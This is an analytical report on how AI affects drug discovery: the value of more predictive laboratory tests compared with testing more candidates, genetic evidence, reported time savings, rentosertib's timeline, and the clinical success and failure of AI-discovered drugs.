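Competition from generics would reduce the benefit of faster discovery. AI might design a dozen new ulcer drugs in a week, but patients would gain little from them and companies would struggle to sell them. Faster discovery is worth more for diseases that still lack a good drug, but the laboratory models for those diseases are often the least reliable. Any successful drug would also eventually become a cheap generic, which is good for patients but raises the standard for the next drug.

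Designing molecules faster would leave the demand for evidence of safety and efficacy largely unchanged, because it doesn't make people more willing to accept harm. Regulators could drop some required studies if AI predicted side effects well enough, but they would first need evidence that the predictions were reliable.

Cheaper discovery could make overspending worse. In cancer, high prices have attracted so much investment that many companies are pursuing the same few targets, and around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018. Scannell compares this to a gold rush and expects AI to cause more gold rushes. If candidates cost almost nothing to make, companies may pay for more trials of similar drugs.

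AI could reduce the problem of misleading laboratory tests or repeat it on a larger scale. Scannell told Lubroth that he has seen companies choose a biological test because it is easy to automate, then use AI to optimise molecules for it. He is more optimistic about companies that start with human data or work hard to make a test realistic before using AI to scale it up.

If the easy discoveries are gone, AI could help most directly by making some of the hard ones easier. For example, a program that accurately predicted which molecules can enter bacteria would address one of the main obstacles GlaxoSmithKline met in its 70 screens. The company would still have to find a dose that kills the infection without harming the patient, pay for the trials, and sell the new antibiotic alongside cheap generics that cure most infections.

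## Why predicting human results matters more than testing more candidates

Companies can choose better drugs for human trials by testing more candidates in the laboratory or by using tests that better predict results in patients. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) compared the two approaches with a mathematical model and found that a small improvement in prediction can help as much as a huge increase in the number of candidates tested.

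### The decision model

In the model, every candidate has one score for its result in a laboratory test and another for how well it would do in patients. A candidate is good if its patient score is high enough, for example, for approval. The company can't see that score, so it takes forward the candidates that do best in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley measured the test's predictive validity as the correlation, r, between the two scores. The correlation is 0 if the test is no better than chance and 1 if it ranks candidates perfectly.

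A company that tests more candidates can be more selective. If it needs one candidate and accepts only the top thousandth, it has to test about 1,000.

Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 is good, and that test scores and human results both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have a correlation of 0.4. If a company takes forward the top thousandth of candidates on the test, about 14% of them will be good. If it tests ten times as many and takes forward only the top ten-thousandth, the share rises to 21%. If it keeps the original number and cutoff but improves the test's correlation to 0.5, the share rises to 23%.

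Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation between test scores and human results by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes as much as testing a hundred times as many. When the correlation is close to zero, testing more candidates hardly helps, because the top scorers are little better than the rest. The results were mostly similar with other distributions of scores. The model applies best to the early stages, where good candidates are rare, and less well to late trials, where many of the remaining drugs work.

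### Choosing the best of many candidates

A simpler calculation shows why the correlation matters so much. Suppose a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. If both scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations above the average, then

expected benefit of the chosen candidate = r × expected highest score among N candidates

The formula includes r because a very high score is usually due partly to luck or a quirk of the test, so the candidate's true benefit tends to be less exceptional. The highest score grows slowly with N because extreme scores are rare.

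| Candidates tested | Expected highest score | Benefit if r = 0.4 | Benefit if r = 0.5 | Benefit if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

With a correlation of 0.40, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected benefit from 1.00 to 1.54. Raising the correlation to 0.61 would give the same benefit with only 100 candidates. With a correlation of 0.6, a company can expect about as good a drug from 1,000 candidates as it could from a million with a correlation of 0.4.

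Better tests become more valuable as the number of candidates grows, so they will matter more if AI makes candidates abundant. For a company testing 100 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as testing 7 times as many. For a company already testing 10,000, it helps about as much as testing 80 times as many.

The calculation leaves out cost. A slightly better test that costs 1,000 times as much per candidate may not be worth using. The calculation also assumes that the correlation is as strong among the top scorers as among the rest. It may be weaker among the top scorers if chemists have repeatedly adjusted a molecule to do well in one test.

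Scannell and colleagues estimated the financial value of better prediction by treating everything a company does before Phase I as one large test. Raising the test's correlation with results in people from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters trials. But a company would need results in people for hundreds of candidates to reliably tell those two correlations apart, and it rarely has that many.

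### Why pass rates can mislead

Companies usually estimate a drug's value from the chance that it passes each stage, as in Paul and colleagues' model. In his interview with Lubroth, Scannell explained that these calculations have no place for the quality of the decisions. His solution is to split the pass rate into two parts:

pass rate = P(good) × true positive rate + P(bad) × false positive rate

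P(good) and P(bad) are the shares of candidates entering the stage that are good and bad. The true positive rate is the share of good candidates that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of bad ones that pass.

Suppose that 5% of candidates are good, and that a test passes 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 40 good ones and 380 bad ones pass, so about 10% of those that pass are good. If a better test passes only 20% of the bad candidates, 40 good ones and 190 bad ones pass, and the share that are good rises to about 17%. The next stage then has to test about 6 candidates for each good one, instead of about 11.

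The better test passes 23% of candidates instead of 42%, so a company that judged its laboratory by how many candidates it advanced would think the laboratory had become worse. The laboratory could also pass 42% by choosing at random, but then only 5% of the candidates it passed would be good.

Mellnik and Scannell (2025) built this idea into a full valuation model in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*. They treated success as a matter of degree because an approved drug can still sell badly. For each stage, the model distinguishes the result a company observes, the result it would get without random error, and the drug's real potential. A large trial reduces random error, but if it measures the wrong thing, even a precise result is a poor guide to the drug's potential.

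In Mellnik and Scannell's main example, a candidate starts with about a 5% chance of earning more than an alternative investment. The chance rises to 6% after preclinical testing, 11% after Phase I, 24% after Phase II, and 38% after Phase III and review. If the tests had no predictive validity, the same share of candidates would pass each stage, but the chance would stay at 5%. Mellnik and Scannell chose the inputs to match Paul and colleagues' pass rates, so the example illustrates the model rather than measuring real trials.

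They also calculated that, in a single trial, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the chance of a worthwhile return by 18% in relative terms, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 added only 1.5%. This result depends on how selective the trial is. Theirs passed 39% of candidates, so even a perfect test would have let through many bad ones. In the earlier example, where a company accepts only the top thousandth, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the share of accepted candidates that are good from about 72% to 93%.

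### Evidence from human genetics

Genetic differences between people can show what a drug might do. For example, if people with a less active version of a protein rarely develop a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may help prevent it.

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) covers 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease, from development programmes since 2000. A pairing had genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. Pairings with this support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without it, and 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause. In most disease areas the advantage was largest in Phases II and III, which makes sense if genetics helps companies choose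 targets that matter in the disease.

Researchers discovered most of the genetic links after the drug programmes had started. In one way this makes the comparison fairer, because companies couldn't have favoured these programmes for evidence they didn't yet have. But the comparison doesn't show how well companies would do if they chose targets for their genetic support. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested whether older genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that Mendelian evidence did.

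Much work also remains after finding a genetic link before there is a drug. In type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence are targets of marketed drugs. Genome-wide studies, which compare the DNA of large numbers of people, have linked 862 genes to the disease, but only 3 of those without Mendelian evidence are targets of marketed drugs. Some of the others may lead to drugs, but many will be difficult to target. Minikel and colleagues also did not account for whether a drug should block a gene's protein or increase its activity, which a company has to know before it can design the drug.

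Genetics could still make a large difference, because only about 7% of the pairings that reached human trials had genetic support. If companies raised that share to half and the 2.6-fold advantage held, the overall success rate would rise by about 60%. By comparison, raising Phase II success from 34% to 50% in Paul and colleagues' model would increase overall success by about 47%.

Much of this benefit may still be to come, because most of the links in the analysis date from the past few years. Programmes that began because of genetic evidence reached a first trial an average of 13 years after the genetic discovery, and approval after 21 years. Part of the 13 years passed before anyone started a project, so faster discovery could save more time here than the 5.5 years that the early stages normally take.

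### Evidence from a company and a liver test

Before 2011, AstraZeneca was bringing more compounds into late development than the average company, but more of them were failing there, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018). In 2011 it began choosing projects based on whether they had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. By AstraZeneca's own account, the share of candidates that got from selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Paul and colleagues' model implies about 9% for the same steps.

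This is encouraging, but it only compares one company before and after, and success rates across the industry also began to recover during those years. AstraZeneca's earlier record was unusually bad, so some improvement was likely anyway. Few candidates chosen in 2012 could have finished Phase III by 2016, so the 19% must largely combine results from different drugs at different stages. BioCentury adds that the drugs were conventional types acting on well-established targets, and that unfamiliar biology would be a harder test of the rules.

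Better tests can also identify unsafe drugs. A liver chip is a small device in which human liver cells grow in a channel of flowing liquid. In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) used 870 chips to test 27 drugs, some known to damage the liver in people. According to *A proof-of-concept study poised to remodel the drug development process*, a commentary on the work, the team tested the drugs blind, used cells from three donors and found that the chips reproduced human responses.

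Checking a test against drugs whose effects in people are already known is a good way to measure its validity, but 27 drugs is a small sample. Even if a test classified all of them correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. Many of the researchers worked for Emulate, which makes the chip, and Scannell was a co-author. A chip that detects liver damage also can't show whether a drug treats the disease, so it wouldn't prevent the most common kind of late failure.

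### A test can be good for one disease and poor for another

Cancer research shows why a single correlation can mislead. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute routinely tested compounds on two fast-growing lines of mouse leukaemia cells. Some human blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The drugs found this way worked well against fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but gave most patients with advanced cancer little benefit. Scannell and colleagues point out that doctors had known since the 1960s that a tumour's growth rate predicts how well it responds to these drugs.

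A simple test can be a good one. Companies could not practically develop drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly until researchers got the virus's genetic material to copy itself reliably in laboratory cells. These cells were a very incomplete model of a patient with liver disease, but they reproduced the process the drugs had to stop.

Checking whether a test resembles the human disease doesn't take long. Scannell and colleagues estimate that an expert would need several weeks to draw up criteria for Alzheimer's disease, then a week or two to assess each rodent model. Yet a review of 28 of the documents that companies give to doctors before Phase I found that fewer than a third included any attempt to justify the choice of animal model.

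When no good test exists, less testing may be best. European and US regulators allow Phase I cancer trials with relatively little animal evidence that the drug works, although they still require safety studies. Some companies still spend heavily on animal efficacy studies that predict little about results in humans. Without those studies, they would save time and money and not choose drugs much less well.

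### Why companies underinvest in better tests

Once a good test has led to cheap, effective drugs, companies have little further use for it, so its developer has limited time to earn money from it. The larger problem is that other companies can benefit from the test without paying for it.

Cancer researchers told Scannell, who described the conversation to Lubroth, that they knew their laboratory models were poor. But if they spent a lot on a better one and used it to find a target, they said, the first trial results would reveal the target to competitors, who could then make their own drugs against it. A patent protects a molecule much better than it protects the knowledge that a target works.

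Suppose a new test would cost $150 million to develop and save each of five companies $100 million. No company would develop it alone, although together they would gain $350 million.

Hepatitis C shows that the money tends to go to the companies that sell drugs rather than to those who invent the laboratory methods behind them. Gilead's drug sofosbuvir was so profitable that it caused a political controversy, while few people outside the field have heard of the laboratory method that made such drugs possible. Scannell and colleagues also note that in March 2022 the ten largest contract research organisations, which carry out tests and trials for drug makers, were worth only about 7.5% as much as the ten largest drug companies. This comparison is a rough guide at best, because inventing new tests is only a small part of what research organisations do.

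Standard financial models make the problem worse because they can't be used to value a better test. Under a simple rule from Mellnik and Scannell, a test that raises the chance of ending up with a worthwhile drug by one percentage point is worth $10 million for a drug that would be worth $1 billion. By this rule, an equally good test is worth much less for a disease that mostly affects poor people, however many of them it would help.

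Individual researchers also have reasons to avoid the subject. Scannell told Lubroth that people rarely admit their models are bad because they fear managers will cancel their programmes. In universities, an exciting result that turns out to be wrong can help a career more than years spent checking whether a mouse model resembles the human disease.

Companies could share the cost of new tests, as they already do for some data and research standards. Scannell and colleagues recommend this but say joint projects have so far focused less on better ways of choosing drugs.

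When good evidence is public, companies may all act on it at once. Scannell and colleagues argue that this has happened with genetic evidence in cancer and rare diseases, and that the crowding cancels out some of the financial benefit. Minikel and colleagues' data suggest that crowding affects only a few popular areas. Companies had trialled drugs targeting 19 of 25 cancer-promoting genes in one favoured family, but had tried only about 1% of all gene-disease pairings with genetic support.

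### Where AI could improve prediction

Machine learning already helps researchers make use of genetics. A genome-wide study usually identifies a stretch of DNA, often without showing which nearby gene affects the disease. Minikel and colleagues estimated which gene was responsible using scores from a model trained on known examples. Drugs with genetic support had a larger advantage in trials when the score was higher. Better models of this kind could help researchers choose better targets, which faster chemistry can't do.

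AI could also combine evidence from several imperfect tests. If k tests each have a correlation of r with benefit in patients, and a correlation of c with one another, their average has a correlation of

r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

If four tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with human results and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests, c, is 0.16, and the four combined have a correlation of 0.66 with human results. If the tests mostly repeat one another and c is 0.8, the combined figure is only 0.43. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can make decisions worse if it largely duplicates the first and predicts human results less well. An AI system that searched for tests with different weaknesses could therefore be more useful than one that ran the same test faster.

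Scannell says he co-founded the company Etheros because of evidence like this. Its compounds had protected nerve cells in 12 placebo-controlled, double-blind studies in macaques, rats, mice and pigs, with conditions ranging from spinal damage to normal ageing. He reasoned that such different models were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. He has a financial interest in this argument, and only trials can show whether it holds in patients.

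### What poor training data would prevent

An AI model trained on the results of a laboratory test can inherit the test's weaknesses. Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.3 with benefit in patients, and the model predicts the test's results with a correlation of 0.9. If the model has no other information about patients, its correlation with benefit is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. Even a model that predicted the test perfectly would only reach 0.3. Using the 0.27 model to choose the best of a million virtual molecules would give an expected benefit 1.31 standard deviations above the average. Using a test with a correlation of 0.4 to choose the best of only 1,000 real molecules would give almost the same result, 1.30.

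To solve this problem, the model needs data on what happens in people, which are scarce, rather than more data from the same test. Scannell and Bosley estimate that doctors can observe the effects of only about 1,000 approved drug molecules. Failed trials add more examples, but a drug that failed because the dose was too low misleads a model about its target. The candidates that companies rejected in the laboratory never reached human trials, so a model can't easily learn which rejections were mistakes.

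The published research is unreliable too. According to *Reproducibility of science*, scientists at the drug company Bayer could replicate only about a quarter of the studies they checked, and scientists at Amgen could confirm only 11% of a set of landmark findings. A capable AI system might spot weak experiments and give them less weight, but it could not recover the results that properly done experiments would have produced.

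These limits are less severe for properties that laboratories can measure cheaply and accurately, such as whether a molecule dissolves or how tightly it binds to a protein. Scannell expects AI to help most with chemistry and to do poorly on many diseases that lack good treatments, where the data are worst. Better biological data would help, such as data from human tissue or from patients who have already taken similar drugs.

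Developers also need an honest test of their models. *Blind Challenges Let Us See the Path Forward for Predictive Models* (2025) questions whether AI models for drug discovery predict as well as claimed. In a blind challenge, developers submit predictions before they can see the answers, so they can't adjust a model to fit them. Checking the predictions is quick when the answers are laboratory measurements, but to learn whether a drug helps patients, developers have to wait years for Phase II results.

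## What AI has changed so far: faster discovery and the clinical record

AI-discovered drugs are drug candidates whose target or molecule was found or designed largely with machine learning. By most accounts, the first one entered human trials in January 2020. Enough have followed to compare their discovery times, and to some extent their trial results, with those of other drugs.

### How researchers use AI in discovery

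When researchers choose a target, machine learning lets them combine far more evidence from diseased tissue, genetics and published papers than a person could read. A common tool is the knowledge graph, a network whose points are genes, diseases and drugs and whose lines are known relationships between them. A model can then suggest missing lines, such as one between a disease and a protein not previously connected with it. Niazi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, warns that these methods reproduce biases in the data, and that programs searching the literature find false links when papers use ambiguous words.

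Once the team has a target, programs can generate new molecules as well as search virtual libraries. A diffusion model, for instance, starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a molecule with the properties the chemists want. Some of its designs are chemically impossible, and others are too hard to make.

Chemists make and test a batch of the most promising compounds the model suggests, then feed the results back into it. The model then predicts which changes would improve potency, absorption and safety together, and the chemists make the next batch. Making and testing compounds still takes weeks of laboratory work, so AI saves time mainly by reducing the number of rounds.

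### Reported time savings

Almost every published discovery time comes from the company that did the work. The table gives examples from *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that works on AI for drug companies, and from Delphi Digital's *The AI-designed drug pipeline*, which is written for investors.

| Drug or programme | Company | What the time covers | Time |
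|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon | Exploratory research | Under 12 months |
| More than 20 programmes, 2021–2024 | Insilico Medicine | Start to candidate | 12–18 months |
| REC-1245 | Recursion | Biological discovery to candidate | 18 months |
| GB-0669 | Generate:Biomedicines | Computer design to human trial | 17 months |
| IAM1363 | Iambic | Start to human trial | 2 years |

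The usual comparison is with an industry average of 4.5 years, which Paul and colleagues also assumed. That average doesn't come from a group of similar projects that didn't use AI. Insilico's 12 to 18 months would be a saving of 1.5 to 3.5 years, using baselines from Sygnature Discovery's best case of about three years up to the industry average.

The true saving is probably towards the lower end. The times cover only programmes that produced a candidate, and companies are more likely to publicise the quick ones. Some projects also had a head start. DSP-1181 acts on a serotonin receptor that chemists had studied for decades, and GB-0669 is an antibody against the COVID-19 virus, for which the target was fairly obvious.

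Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, reviewed the wider literature and put the time saved in finding targets and hits at 30% to 70%. They caution that such figures come from industry reports or models. If the same saving applied to all 4.5 years of discovery, a 13.5-year project would finish 1.4 to 3.2 years sooner, or 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast.

AI drug companies have taken longer to reach trials than their fastest projects suggest. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an analysis by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), reports a median of 6.5 years between a company's founding and its first Phase I trial. Companies presumably spent much of this time building software and laboratories, so their later drugs should reach trials faster. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company set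 up in 2021 to design drugs with the protein-structure program AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By July it had not announced a drug candidate or given one to a patient, and its chief executive had moved the target for first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

### Rentosertib: from target to Phase III

Rentosertib is the best case for measuring what AI saved, because Insilico used AI to find both the target and the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. It blocks a protein called TNIK. According to one of the trial's lead investigators, nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

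Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a candidate. It announced the candidate in February 2021, so the project must have started in about August 2019. It announced the first human dose in November 2021. The later dates in the calendar come from the company and from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Date | Event | Years from start |
|---|---|---|
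| About August 2019 | Search for a target begins | 0 |
| February 2021 | Candidate announced | 1.5 |
| November 2021 | First human dose | 2.3 |
| June 2025 | Phase IIa results published | 5.8 |
| 9 September 2026 | First Phase III dose | 7.1 |
| October 2029 | Main Phase III results expected | 10.2 |
| September 2029 to September 2030 | Approval, if all goes well | 10.1–11.1 |

The last row uses the lead investigator's estimate of three to four years from the start of Phase III to approval. Three years looks too optimistic, because the main results are due a month later. Even four years would leave only 11 months to analyse the data, prepare the application and get through review.

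The whole project should therefore take 10 to 11 years, of which discovery took 1.5, or about a seventh. If discovery had taken the usual 4.5 years, the total would have been 13 to 14 years, so AI would have saved about three years and made the project roughly 1.3 times as fast. Preclinical testing was also quick, at about nine months, though it is unclear how much AI contributed.

Since then, rentosertib has moved at an ordinary pace. If regulators approve it on the investigator's schedule, it will have spent 7.8 to 8.8 years in trials and review, close to the industry median. Fifteen months passed between the publication of the Phase IIa results and the first Phase III dose, nearly as long as the search for the target and the molecule took.

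Insilico's 18 months ended when it chose a candidate, before any human had taken the drug. Some accounts give a faster timeline. Niazi, for example, writes that the drug went from target discovery to Phase II in about 18 months.

### How good are rentosertib's results?

In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar. Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo.

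That is a difference of about 119 mL, but with so few patients it could be far from the true effect. The researchers reported 95% confidence intervals for the change in each group, 11 to 186 mL on the highest dose and −116 to 76 mL on placebo, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 240 mL. The highest dose also had the best result of the three schedules, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate a benefit.

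The results justify a larger trial, but they don't establish that the drug works. The Phase III trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres over 52 weeks. Its main measurement is the yearly decline in lung capacity, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The year of treatment can't be shortened, and recruitment will probably take most of the other two years before the results, even though each centre needs only about seven patients.

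### The first count of trial results

One promising drug isn't enough to tell whether AI improves the odds of success in general. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues, a team led by the consulting firm BCG, published the first industry-wide count of clinical trial results for AI-discovered molecules. By December 2023, 24 of these molecules had completed Phase I and 21 had succeeded, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, a summary of the study. The researchers compared this result with a historical success rate of 40% to 65%. In Phase II, four out of ten succeeded.

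| | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | BIO's rate | Wong and colleagues' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 52% | 66% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 29% | 58% |

The Phase I result is unlikely to be pure luck. If each drug had a 66% chance of passing, 21 or more of the 24 would pass only about 2% of the time.

We can learn very little from the Phase II result. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports an analysis in which the data company PitchBook presented the 40% success rate as an improvement on the industry's 29%. But if ten drugs each had a 29% chance of success, at least four would succeed about a third of the time. The 40% also looks poor compared with the 58% that Wong and colleagues found by a different method.

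If the Phase I advantage is real and nothing else changes, raising Phase I success from 52% to 87.5% would increase the likelihood of approval from 7.9% to about 13%, using BIO's rates for the other stages. The uncertainty in the Phase I rate gives a range of 10% to 15%. If Phase II success also rose to 40%, the likelihood of approval would reach about 18%.

A better Phase I rate would also save money. In Paul and colleagues' model, raising it to 87.5% cuts the cost per approval by about $156 million, less than the $190 million saved by raising Phase II success to 50%. Both gains would disappear if AI companies were simply more lenient in Phase I and the extra drugs failed later.

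### Why might AI-discovered drugs do better in Phase I?

The most encouraging explanation is that the molecules are better. Phase I mainly tests safety and absorption, which depend partly on properties that AI can help chemists improve, such as how well a molecule dissolves and which proteins it affects besides its target. If AI improved chemistry more than the choice of targets, success would rise more in Phase I than in Phase II, which fits the results so far.

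PitchBook suggested that better target selection might explain the high Phase I success rate. This seems less likely, because better targets should matter most in Phase II.

Another possibility is that many of the drugs were not new. Before 2020, most AI-discovered drugs in trials were existing drugs that researchers had used AI to repurpose. Their share had fallen to about 15% by 2023, but it was probably higher among drugs that had completed Phase I by then. A drug that people have taken before is likely to pass another safety trial. If six of the 21 successes were existing drugs, for example, the success rate for new molecules would be 15 out of 18. The confidence interval would be 59% to 96%, which includes the ordinary rate of 66%.

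Familiar targets could have a similar effect, because earlier drugs have already shown that people can tolerate blocking them. AI companies have a technical reason to prefer these targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) describes an independent test of programs that predict how a drug binds to a protein. The programs did much better on examples that resembled their training data, and mostly reproduced binding patterns from that data.

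However, companies that don't use AI also favour familiar targets. In an analysis described in *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026), Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, found that just 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairings in the industry's 2024 pipeline. Familiarity can explain the difference in Phase I only if AI companies rely on known targets even more than other companies do. This is hard to check. *AI Drug Discovery*, an earlier BCG study of 24 AI companies, found detailed information on targets for only about a quarter of the programmes.

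Unrecorded failures are another problem, because a small private company can drop a drug without announcing it, or stop describing it as an AI drug. Eight such failures would reduce the success rate from 88% (21 of 24) to 66% (21 of 32), and 16 would reduce it to BIO's 52%. A start-up with one or two drugs also has a strong incentive to call Phase I a success and continue, because its survival may depend on raising more money.

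Better chemistry probably explains some of the high success rate, but the published data can't show how much. A fair test would require listing AI-discovered drugs before they enter Phase I, then comparing each with a drug of the same type discovered without AI, for the same disease and with an equally familiar target.

### What the 2026 counts add

According to IntuitionLabs, Haque and colleagues counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 (51.3%) had completed Phase I and eight (6.8%) had completed Phase II. These percentages are not success rates, because many of the other drugs were still in trials and a completed trial can have a disappointing result.

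The new count came more than two years after Jayatunga and colleagues' count and has more than twice as many completed Phase I trials, but it has only eight in Phase II, compared with their ten. The two teams must therefore have used different definitions or sources. They may, for example, have treated existing drugs differently. Other trackers list more than 173 AI-designed programmes in trials, almost 50% more than Haque and colleagues counted.

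There is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug. At one extreme, AI proposes a new target and designs the molecule, as with rentosertib. At the other, a company uses a program to speed up one step of an otherwise conventional project. Some broad counts of "AI-enabled" drugs include both. As more companies adopt AI for routine work, these counts will eventually include almost every new drug, so comparing AI-discovered drugs with the rest will mean little.

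The higher success rates that the IQVIA Institute reported for AI-enabled programmes in 2025 came from emerging companies. These companies differ from large drug makers in the diseases they choose and in how readily they continue with a drug, so AI may not be the reason for the higher rates.

Khairil and colleagues are less optimistic and put the likelihood of approval for AI-discovered drugs at 8% to 12%, within the normal range. This can only be an assumption, because almost none of these drugs have had time to get through Phase III.

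If AI raised the Phase II success rate from the usual 29% to 40%, researchers would need results from about 140 drugs to detect the improvement reliably. If it raised the rate to 50%, about 40 would be enough. Haque and colleagues counted only eight drugs that had completed Phase II, so even a large improvement could go unnoticed.

### Drugs that failed

Designing drugs faster has not prevented failures in clinical development. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was the first AI-designed candidate to enter trials. Faster design had saved perhaps three years, but the developers dropped the drug in 2022, two years after Phase I began, and it never reached Phase II. Published accounts disagree about the reason. Niazi writes that the drug had a favourable safety profile, while Mao and Yan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, say that a neuropsychiatric candidate,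 apparently the same drug, was stopped on safety grounds.

CAS, an organisation that catalogues chemical research, lists DSP-1181 among the first three AI-designed candidates to enter trials, all of them designed with Exscientia's software. Exscientia stopped the trial of another of the three, the cancer drug EXS21546, in 2023 after concluding that it would be difficult to find a dose high enough to work without causing too much harm.

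BenevolentAI's BEN-2293, an eczema treatment applied to the skin, reached Phase II. It blocked a family of receptors involved in itching and inflammation. In a 28-day trial with 91 adults, it was safe but did not reduce either symptom enough to meet the trial's goals. After the results in April 2023, the company cut 180 jobs.

Recursion's REC-994 had a less clear result. The company found it by using software to compare images of cells and identify compounds that made diseased cells look healthier. It tested the drug in people with cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. These lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo, but with about 20 patients in each group, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025)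 describes the drug as safe, with little evidence that it worked. Recursion dropped it in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm the early signs of benefit.

Another company, Verge Genomics, used AI to find a potential treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In an early trial, blood levels of a protein that indicates nerve damage rose, though the researchers had expected them to fall. Like BEN-2293 and REC-994, the drug reached a trial that tested the idea behind it, and the results did not support that idea, so making the molecule faster would only have led to the same result sooner.

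Computer-aided design doesn't guarantee safety either. Schrödinger, a company known for simulating the physics of how molecules bind, stopped developing a blood cancer drug called SGR-2921 in August 2025. Two patients in the drug's Phase I trial had died from causes related to the treatment.

This record is too short to show whether AI-discovered drugs fail more or less often than others. It does support the conclusion of a 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* by Shaywitz, Andreas Bender, Scannell and others. They call the evidence of clinical benefit from AI "disappointingly limited" and argue that too much of the work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target. Public databases already contain more than a million such molecules, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

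### The strongest late-stage candidates

As of 18 November 2026, when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest case is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that was already on the market. BenevolentAI used its software to suggest it for COVID-19 in early 2020, and the FDA authorised this use that November. The authorisation came so quickly partly because doctors already knew the drug's dose and side effects, and partly because of the pandemic.

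GB-0895, from Generate:Biomedicines, is an antibody for severe asthma. It entered Phase III about nine months before rentosertib, although Insilico Medicine (2026) calls its rentosertib trial the world's first Phase III trial of a generative AI-driven drug. Either drug could be called the first, depending on how much of the discovery process must involve AI. Generate used AI to optimise an antibody against a known target, whereas Insilico also used it to find the target. GB-0895 stays in the body so long that patients should need only two injections a year. Its two trials will enrol almost 1,600 people, and results are due in late 2028 or early 2029.

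Moderna and Merck use AI to choose which mutations in each patient's tumour to target, then make an mRNA treatment that trains the immune system to recognise them. The companies have announced that in a Phase III trial the treatment, given with Keytruda, met its goal of delaying the cancer's return. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) treats this more as a way of making decisions for individual patients than as a new way of developing drugs. The result may still be the best evidence so far that targets chosen by AI can help patients.

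The candidate nearest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Takeda also tested it against deucravacitinib, an approved pill that acts on the same protein, TYK2. Skin cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

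People dispute whether this would be the first approval of an AI-discovered drug. Nimbus and Schrödinger assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics simulations. The simulations use the forces between atoms to calculate how strongly a molecule should bind. Researchers already had good evidence that TYK2 was a useful target. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound his company identified in 2020.

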